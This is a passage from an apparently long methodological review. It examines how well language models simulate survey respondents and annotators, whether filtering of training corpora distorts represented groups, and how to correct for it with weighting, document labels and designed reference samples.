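The best evidence for using language models as stand-ins comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. On a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 reached 91% and laypeople 84%. But a model can predict an experiment's effect correctly while getting people's opinions wrong. If it puts support at 70% among people who read a message and 65% among those who didn't, and the true figures are 50% and 45%, it is 20 points off on opinion and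 exactly right about the message's effect. A filter that shifted both figures equally would not change the predicted effect. GPT-4's predictions for particular groups were substantially worse than those for the whole population.

Anthis and colleagues also describe a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model in its prompts. The model predicted a person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. The interviews also reduced the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This may be because a transcript contains the person's own words, which the corpus can lack, but researchers have to reach the person to get a transcript.

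Without such transcripts, models predict people's average answers better than the spread of those answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to 22 questions. The model ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71) but poorly by variance (0.31). Its answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. The sample size needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who relied on the simulation would recruit 600 people when she needed 1,000. Fine-tuning the model raised the variance to 0.09, but the full distribution still differed significantly from the human one on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

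The problem also appears in tasks that don't ask for opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a word-listing task. Many gave plausible average counts, but none showed the full range of human performance.

Asking a model for percentages often works better than asking it to play many people. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o each question 50 times with the same description of a person. For 57% of the pairs of person and question, all 50 answers were identical. Each description had only six attributes, so it fits many people who disagree, and the answers should vary more than one real person's would. When they combined the answers of 100 simulated people, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match Pew's results, compared with 22% when they asked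 GPT-4o for the distribution directly.

This difference helps explain why studies of silicon samples disagree. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked three base models and their assistant versions 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models answered in their own words, as interviewees, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's four options. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match people's, averaged over the general public and six groups.

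| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| Equal shares for all four options | 27.1% | 27.1% |

The base models were closer to people, but by this measure they barely beat guessing that every answer was equally common. They clearly beat that guess when near misses earned credit. When asked for percentages instead, the assistants were generally more accurate than the base models.

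A silicon sample can get every percentage right and still misrepresent how individuals combine their opinions. Suppose half of the public supports stricter gun laws and half supports lower taxes. A sample in which everyone supports exactly one of the two could match both figures, but it would leave out people who support both or neither. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) used two US surveys to measure how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. Under their main settings, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring any connection between a person's views on different subjects. Simulated people may be too consistent to represent real people who combine opinions that don't usually go together.

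### Three ways a filter could change the answers

These results don't show where the errors come from. A filter could contribute in three ways, each with its own signs, but other causes can produce the same signs.

| What the filter did | What to look for | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed most of what a group wrote | Naming a different group hardly changes the answers, or answers within the group vary too little | Post-training |
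| Kept text about the group, or imitations of it | Answers resemble outsiders' guesses, or groups differ too much | Outsiders wrote most of the text to begin with, or an assistant is role-playing |
| Kept members who write in the register it favors | Open answers are too long, formal and orderly | Post-training, or a lack of real survey answers online |

A filter can remove most of a group's text without changing the balance of opinion in what remains. If it keeps 5% of rural people's text regardless of opinion, 40% of the remaining text still supports the policy, though a model might learn too little from it and reproduce other people's opinions instead. But if the filter keeps 5% of the text by rural supporters and 10% of the text by rural opponents, support in the rural text falls from 40% to 25%. Using backstories in the right proportions can't correct this. In the earlier example, overall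 support in the silicon sample would be 42.5% instead of 50%.

There is some reason to suspect this of GPT-3, the first model used for silicon samples. Its web text had passed through a quality filter, and when Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter, it gave lower scores to rural school newspapers and to writing on personal subjects. Their study didn't test whether rural people's writing also got different scores depending on their opinions.

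Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) provide the best evidence that models draw on text about a group, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. They then checked which set of answers was closer to those of four models from 2023.

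When models were asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, their answers as a White person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one of its answers focused on not being able to see images of the border. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to what Black men wrote, perhaps because names appear beside text their owners wrote, while anyone can use a label in their writing.

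Wang and colleagues trace this to the web itself, where text rarely comes with its author's identity. Filtering could make it worse, as the imitations of African American Language (AAL) in C4 suggest, but their study doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

They also found that the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group, and they attribute this to the training objective, which they say favors the most likely answer. This explanation seems incomplete. If 70% of a group's text gives one answer and 30% gives another, a perfectly trained model will give both in those proportions. All four models had received post-training, which could have removed the variety.

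The register that filtering favors should show most clearly in open answers. People type a few words into a survey box, while a model that learned from tidy explanatory pages may write a balanced paragraph. But assistants also write this way after post-training, and even an unfiltered crawl contains few completed questionnaires, so filtering may not be the cause. Anthis and colleagues warn that a base model may continue a survey as if it were a web page instead of answering it. Researchers should therefore compare the length and formality of simulated answers, from both the assistant and its base model, with what people typed into the same box.

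### Models as annotators

A model used as an annotator should label other people's text as a given group of readers would. Filtering its training data could cause errors in both directions. Models trained on text without toxic pages were worse at recognizing toxicity, so a model trained on little abuse may miss some of it. A model trained on little everyday writing in African American Language (AAL) may label harmless AAL posts as offensive.

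These errors can offset each other in the total. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts, 50 of them in AAL. It misses 25 offensive posts among the other 950 and wrongly flags 25 harmless posts in AAL. It labels 95% of the posts correctly and its count of offensive posts is right, but it mislabels half of the posts in AAL.

The labels that count as correct may have the same fault. If four of the five people who label a post don't speak AAL, they can outvote the one who recognizes it as a friendly greeting. A model that copies the majority is then scored as correct even though it has misjudged the post. Sap and colleagues found that what annotators know about the writer also affects their labels.

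A fair test keeps each group's labels separate. Wang and colleagues moved toward this by asking Black, White and Asian participants whether three messages were toxic, then having language models answer as members of each group. One message was in AAL, one was vulgar and one expressed hostility toward Black people. The models' answers were not noticeably closer to outsiders' imitations than to the groups' own answers, because neither the real groups nor the simulated ones differed much on these tasks. The models' answers were still less varied than people's.

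Wang and colleagues consider labelling one of the less harmful uses of simulation, and say it can be acceptable when human labels would cost too much. But three messages are too few to show that models label AAL fairly. The human and model answers also had different raters, since people rated their own explanations on a five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' explanations.

A researcher can improve on this by having several speakers of AAL label each of a few hundred AAL posts. How often the speakers agree with one another shows how much agreement she can expect from a model. If they agree on 85% of the posts and the model agrees with them on 84%, the model does about as well as another speaker would. If the model agrees with them on only 60%, it does much worse than another speaker would, even if it agrees well with a general panel.

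### Does filtering cause the mismatch?

Something as trivial as the order of the answers can explain part of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. They defined a model's A-bias as

P(A) − 1/k,

where k is the number of options and P(A) is how often the model picks the option labelled "A" when the answers appear in every possible order. A model that picks "A" 80% of the time on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.30. All the models had a substantial bias. With GPT-2, reversing the answers to the question about a person's sex could turn a population with too many men into one with too many women.

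When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on every question, including whether someone had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Even for GPT-4, the answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

This gives a simpler explanation for some of what Santurkar and colleagues found. If a model splits its answers evenly between two options, it will be 5 points away from a group that splits 55 to 45 and 30 points away from one that splits 80 to 20, whatever it learned about either group. In the Pew polls, base models best matched the groups whose answers were most evenly split, such as moderates and people with low incomes. Widowed people and those over 65 gave the least evenly split answers, so a poor match with widows isn't evidence that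 a filter removed their writing. Santurkar and colleagues' results held up when they reordered the answers, but reordering doesn't remove this effect.

*SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are more accurate on questions where people disagree, and assistants on questions where people agree. The same pattern would appear if base models spread their answers across the options on every question and assistants always gave a single answer, even if neither contained any information about public opinion.

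Averaging over different orders of the answer options can also hide a lack of variety. If a model always picks "A", it gives only one answer in each order but a 50–50 split overall. This may partly explain why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found answers that were too evenly spread, while Jang and colleagues found the same answer repeatedly. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and reworded the questions between calls, the mismatch with Pew fell by 21%, but mainly because the answers became more varied.

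Wording also matters, though perhaps less than order. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the answers moved the responses of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 about four times as far as typing errors in the questions did. Open answers avoid the problem of labels and order but must then be sorted. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the model that sorted them agreed only moderately well with an expert (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

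Post-training is a stronger rival explanation for low variety, because Jang and colleagues changed it while keeping the pretraining corpus fixed. They asked models to produce answers in given proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far the results were from the target. In the OLMo-2 family, this distance rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference optimization and 0.442 after training on rewards. They also added post-training's changes to the base model's weights a quarter at a time, and the distance grew as they added more. Further pretraining on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect. The targets were artificial and didn't represent opinions, but the results show that a model can lose variety without any change in how its corpus is filtered.

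Exaggerated differences between groups may have a similar source. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistants made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are among people, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. The assistants also had different instructions and a higher temperature, so post-training may not explain all of the exaggeration. The shrinking in base models is a better place to look for an effect of the corpus, because it appeared before post-training. Text lost from the corpus could cause it, but so could small models' failure to make full use of a description.

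There is evidence that the choice of training text can change the opinions a model expresses. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), further training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved models in the same direction on a political test. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports that models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases resembled those of their training corpora more than those of surveyed Americans. The first study added text instead of filtering it, and the second shows only a correlation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out text about AI and found limited changes in the models' personality scores. However, none of the three studies asked models to answer as members of particular groups.

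A researcher could test whether filtering causes errors about a group by using the same design as for style, comparing simulated answers from models that differ only in the filter with real answers. A search found no such experiment. C4's blocklist would make a good test case because it removed many harmless pages about gay people. The researcher could ask models trained with and without the blocklist to answer as gay and straight respondents.

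Suppose the average error for gay respondents rises from 10 points without the blocklist to 16 with it, and the error for straight respondents rises from 10 to 12. The blocklist then adds (16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 more points of error for gay respondents than for straight respondents. Until someone runs such an experiment, filtering is a plausible cause of the mismatch between the model's answers and people's, but post-training and question format are better established.

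### Judging a proposed use

A researcher can decide whether a model is good enough for her purpose without knowing why it errs. She needs real respondents from the population she wants to describe, and questions whose results can't be in the model's training data. New questions are best, because the training data may include the published results of old polls. Anthis and colleagues recommend registering the model's predictions before collecting the human answers, so that nobody can tune the prompt to fit those answers.

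1. **Set a baseline.** She compares the model with an equal split of the answers, with the overall human result applied to every group, and with a simple statistical prediction from age, education and so on. *When Synthetic Users Fail* argues for such baselines. A model that can't beat them adds nothing.
2. **Check more than averages.** She compares the variance of the answers, the combinations in which they occur and the size of the differences between groups.
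3. **Check each group she will write about.** With 100 real respondents in a group, the margin of error on a percentage is about 10 points, so the test will miss smaller errors. Halving the margin takes 400 people.
4. **Vary the format.** She shuffles the options, rewords the questions and asks for percentages as well as individual answers. If her conclusion changes, it depends on the format.
5. **Compare the base version with the assistant.** If only the assistant is wrong about a group, post-training or its prompt is the likely cause. If both are wrong in the same way, she should look at the corpus, although a shared error doesn't prove that a filter caused it.

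The last comparison is often impossible for the strongest models because their makers rarely release the base versions. That limits what she can say about causes, but the other checks still apply.

What she may do with the model depends on which checks it passes.

| Result on new questions | Reasonable use |
|---|---|
| Beats no baseline | At most, finding confusing wording before people see the questionnaire |
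| Averages right, variance too low | Choosing which questions to ask, but not how many people to recruit |
| Effects of messages right, opinions wrong | Choosing which messages to test on people |
| Averages and variance right for each group, combinations wrong | Estimating answers to similar single questions, with regular checks against people |
| Labels match those of a group's own members | Labelling more text of the same kind for that group |

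When a simulation passes a pollster's test, the result applies only to the population, type of question and model version she tested. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that, in Singapore, simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. A pollster who checked only the national average could have missed this, and would have had no grounds for reporting what Malays in that age group think.

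## Correcting for selection and wording the claim

A researcher who knows how often the filters kept each kind of text can undo part of their effect on a count by weighting each kept text by one over the retention rate for its kind. If the filters keep 25% of pages of a certain kind, each kept page of that kind counts as four. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* describes it as a common method in medicine, where a dataset may contain only people who already have a disease.

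### Weighting the kept pages

In the earlier example, a filter kept 5% of the pages with a first-person pronoun and 20% of the others, and pages with a pronoun made up 27% of the result. Each kept page with a pronoun now gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and each of the others gets 1/0.20 = 5. The filter kept 30 pages with a pronoun and 80 without, so the weighted share is

(30 × 20) / (30 × 20 + 80 × 5) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%,

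which is the share before filtering.

Unequal weights cost precision, because a few heavily weighted pages have a large influence on the result. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, gives a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for the number of equally weighted texts that would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Out of 1,000 kept pages, about 273 would have a weight of 20 and 727 a weight of 5, which gives an n_eff of about 650. *balance* (2023), which describes a similar package, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to what is being measured. The 650 therefore applies to features unrelated to pronouns. For the pronoun share, a direct calculation gives about 830.

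Both figures also assume that she knows the retention rates exactly. If she runs the filter on 1,000 pages with a pronoun and it keeps 50, the true rate could easily be between 3.7% and 6.4%. The corrected share could then be between 54% and 67%, even if the corpus has billions of pages. In a genetics simulation, *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* found that weighting cut the average bias from 73.6% to 24.4% when the selection rates were known, but only to 44.5% when they were estimated.

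Weights for one feature don't necessarily correct another. If the filter also gives low scores to pages with contractions, weighting by pronouns will leave contractions too rare. It would be better to weight each page by the inverse of its own chance of being kept. OpenAI's random rule for GPT-3 would have allowed this, since a page with a score of 0.50 had a 2.6% chance and would get a weight of 38. With a fixed cutoff, every page below it has no chance of being kept. The researcher can still recover the share of first-person pages, but she can't learn from the pages that passed how the rejected ones were written.

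### Where weighting fails

Even correct weights can't recover a kind of text that the filters always remove. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* recommends calculating how much such a gap could change the estimate. If a tenth of all posts are behind a login that crawlers can't pass, and the weighted estimate is that 60% of the rest have a given feature, then between 54% and 64% of all posts have it.

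The retention rates must also cover every selection step. Albalak and colleagues describe data selection as a chain of functions, each applied to the output of the one before. Suppose a length rule first keeps 50% of the pages with a pronoun and 80% of the others, and the quality filter then keeps 5% and 20% of what remains. A researcher who corrects only for the quality filter will estimate that 48% of the original pages had a pronoun, when 60% did. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that weights that correct for lost cases require information about those cases, which is often unavailable. Outsiders rarely have this information for the corpora used to train closed models.

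The method works poorly for deduplication because a text's chance of surviving depends on which other texts are in the collection. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* keeps an arbitrary copy of each identical document. It then divides the corpus into 32 parts, looks for near-duplicates within each part and keeps the most recent version. A notice that exists in many slightly different versions could therefore survive anywhere from once to 32 times, depending on which parts contained those versions. The researcher can correct for this only if the builders recorded how many copies they found.

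### Labelling documents instead of deleting them

Researchers would need fewer corrections if corpus builders kept the text and recorded what each filter would have removed. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RedPajama* for RedPajama-V2, which has 113 billion documents in five languages. They computed 46 quality measures, including the number of matches with C4's blocklist and the text's similarity to Wikipedia. Anyone can use these measures to apply C4's or Gopher's rules and read the text those rules would remove.

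The corpus has had some filtering, because its text went through the CCNet pipeline. The labels cover only about 50 trillion of its tokens, which is the size of the part that CCNet rated closer to Wikipedia. The 80 billion documents rated least like Wikipedia may therefore have no labels, although a study of informal writing would need those documents most.

Weber and colleagues trained models with 468 million parameters on different versions of a single 2023 crawl. They averaged each model's scores on a set of tests and measured its perplexity on Paloma, a collection of text from many kinds of sources.

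| Version of the crawl | Average test score | Perplexity on varied text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Near-duplicates removed, Gopher's rules | 37.6 | 34.5 |
| Near-duplicates removed, C4's rules | 36.8 | 56.9 |

The model trained on unfiltered text scored 1.2 points lower on the tests than the one trained on text filtered with Gopher's rules, but it predicted varied text best. Someone who wants a model to reflect how people write may prefer it. The models were small, though, and Paloma includes text from an earlier RedPajama corpus, which could have affected the comparison.

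Builders who label a corpus first can still select training text from it later. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 23.6 billion documents in twelve ways, such as by topic and page type, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours. Models trained on text chosen with simple queries on these labels scored 8.0% below those trained on the best open web dataset in mathematics, but 24.5% above in science and engineering.

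Labels can also show that a single quality score discards useful text. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, worked with a private Amazon corpus sorted into 200 quality levels. They took text from just below the top level and used labels to select pages with, for example, deeper reasoning or information that stays useful for years. The selected text outperformed the unfiltered top level by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding.

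But this selection would make the corpus less representative. Of the documents with the most lasting information, 84.3% were reference or educational pages. Varshney and colleagues also tried keeping only text that wasn't tied to a particular place or culture. This improved reasoning and coding and slightly worsened results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This filter would remove regional news and local government notices, so a builder who judged mainly by reasoning and coding tests would lose much of what people write about where they live.

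### Sampling by register or region

A builder can decide in advance how much of each register to include. The broadest mixture that Myntti and colleagues tested drew equally on seven kinds of text, including forum discussions and speech. Adding those two lowered the scores, so this mixture did worse than the best one, but it still beat a random sample of the source web corpus.

Setting each register's share of the corpus doesn't undo selection within a register. If the forum posts come only from sites that allow crawlers, doubling the posts' share will double the influence of those sites.

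Choosing text by region can have unexpected results if the builder ignores register. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) further trained nine models on 30 million tokens of Québec French, either all formal or all informal. The formal text gave scores 5.3 points higher on average in a test of Québec expressions. The informal text lowered scores on that test in eight of the nine models, but raised scores on a test of standard French expressions in all nine. Testing only on standard French would have suggested that the informal text had helped.

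### Giving the model source information

Builders can also start each training document with a label for its source. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the frequencies in the whole mixture, but with these labels it can learn separate frequencies for each source, and a user can name a source in the prompt.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the source site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as a model trained without addresses on 240 billion. When they kept the addresses until the end, the average fell to 50.3% on prompts without an address. Random strings in place of addresses worked equally well, which suggests that the addresses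 help mainly by marking which documents belong together.

Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source from the text alone. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial languages, labelling half of the examples with their grammar. They then had the models continue unlabelled openings. Given five tokens, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two did about equally well.

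*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) and *Beyond URLs* (2025) also tested FineWeb-Edu's quality scores as labels, and the first found that adding web addresses made perplexity fall faster during training. Every page in FineWeb-Edu had already passed the cutoff, so a model can't learn anything about the rejected pages from these scores. The main experiments by Gao and colleagues have the same limitation because they used DCLM-Baseline. When given a forum's address, a model trained this way can draw only on posts that the DCLM classifier kept. Gao and colleagues measured test scores and toxicity, but not whether the model would use "I" as often as people on that forum do.

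### New corpora and samples of rejected pages

Some writing is so scarce on the web that researchers would have to collect it themselves. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of them, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Reweighting those documents could not show how speakers write to their friends. Speakers would have to contribute such writing and help decide what counts as typical.

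There is little evidence on how this affects models. The closest comparison involves web corpora built for a single language, often with filters designed by native speakers. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, but some of the single-language corpora did better than FineWeb2. A corpus of contributed texts would usually be too small to change pretraining much, but researchers could still use it as a reference sample.

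Publishing rejected pages doesn't make models perform worse. Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2 as it was before filtering, and the software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can keep all duplicates and record which cluster each belongs to. Builders who can't release that much could publish 10,000 random pages from the start of the process and note which step, if any, rejected each one. Researchers could then estimate retention rates. They wouldn't need weights for a common feature, because counting it in those 10,000 pages would give its share to within about one percentage point. Weights would still help with rare phrases, which might appear only in the much larger filtered corpus.

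### Whether an unfiltered crawl is any better

A critic could object that an unfiltered crawl is no better a picture of human writing than a filtered one, since it is full of spam, templates and machine text. Myntti and colleagues, for example, used an English web corpus whose builders had removed duplicates but done little other cleaning. A classifier labelled 421 billion of its tokens as advertising and other commercial text and 306 billion as machine translation, compared with 314 billion as forum discussion. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* lists eight groups of near-duplicates that each contained hundreds of thousands of pages. One group repeated a shop's notice telling customers with disabilities whom to call.

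Filtering can even bring a corpus closer to what people write. Suppose a crawl has 500 recipe pages written by people, 300 of them in the first person, and 500 written by machines, none of them in the first person. The first-person share is 60% among the human pages but only 30% in the whole crawl. A filter then removes every machine page and half of the first-person pages. Of the 350 pages left, 150 are in the first person, or 43%, which is closer to the human share than the crawl's 30%. Weighting the kept pages to match the crawl would return the share to 30%.

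But the filter in this example still removed half of the first-person recipes, and only a comparison with the crawl would show that. To find out how people write, the researcher should instead compare the corpus with a sample designed to represent the population she has named. For British amateur cooks, she could compile a list of food blogs from directories and old crawls, pick blogs at random, and take one random post from each, using a copy saved at the time. Her sample would have gaps too, so she should record how many of the chosen blogs she couldn't find, which would give her some idea of the gaps' size.

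The sample needn't be large. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng to find the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average squared error as a biased survey. If the true share is 60% and a corpus is off by five points, its estimate is about as accurate as one from 100 randomly chosen texts, even if the corpus contains billions. The estimate from the filtered corpus that showed 27% instead of 60% is about as accurate as one from two randomly chosen texts.

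### Wording the finding

Before publishing a claim based on a corpus, a researcher should check that she has done the following.

1. Named the writers, occasions and period that the claim covers, or limited it to the corpus.
2. Said whether she counted pages, words or writers, and how she treated copies.
3. Listed the crawl dates, the extraction tool, every filter with its cutoff, and any text that the builders repeated.
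4. Given the retention rates for texts with and without the feature, or admitted that she doesn't know them.
5. Said which kinds of text could not have been included.
6. Used the words "convention" and "norm" only if she has evidence of what writers expect of one another.

Suppose she has written, "People seldom use the first person on the web." The table shows what she could say instead, depending on her evidence (the figures are invented).

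| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The filtered corpus | "In this corpus, 27% of pages contain a first-person pronoun. We don't know how often the filters kept such pages." |
| Retention rates for the whole chain of filters | "About 60% of pages in the crawl contain a first-person pronoun. The filters kept these pages at a quarter of the rate for other pages." |
| A designed sample | "We chose 1,000 British amateur food bloggers at random and read one random post by each from 2015 to 2020. In 70% of the posts, give or take 3 points, the blogger used a first-person pronoun." |

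None of this evidence supports her original sentence. Only the designed sample allows a claim about writers, and that sample is limited to British amateur food bloggers. She would need a much broader sample to say anything about people on the web in general.
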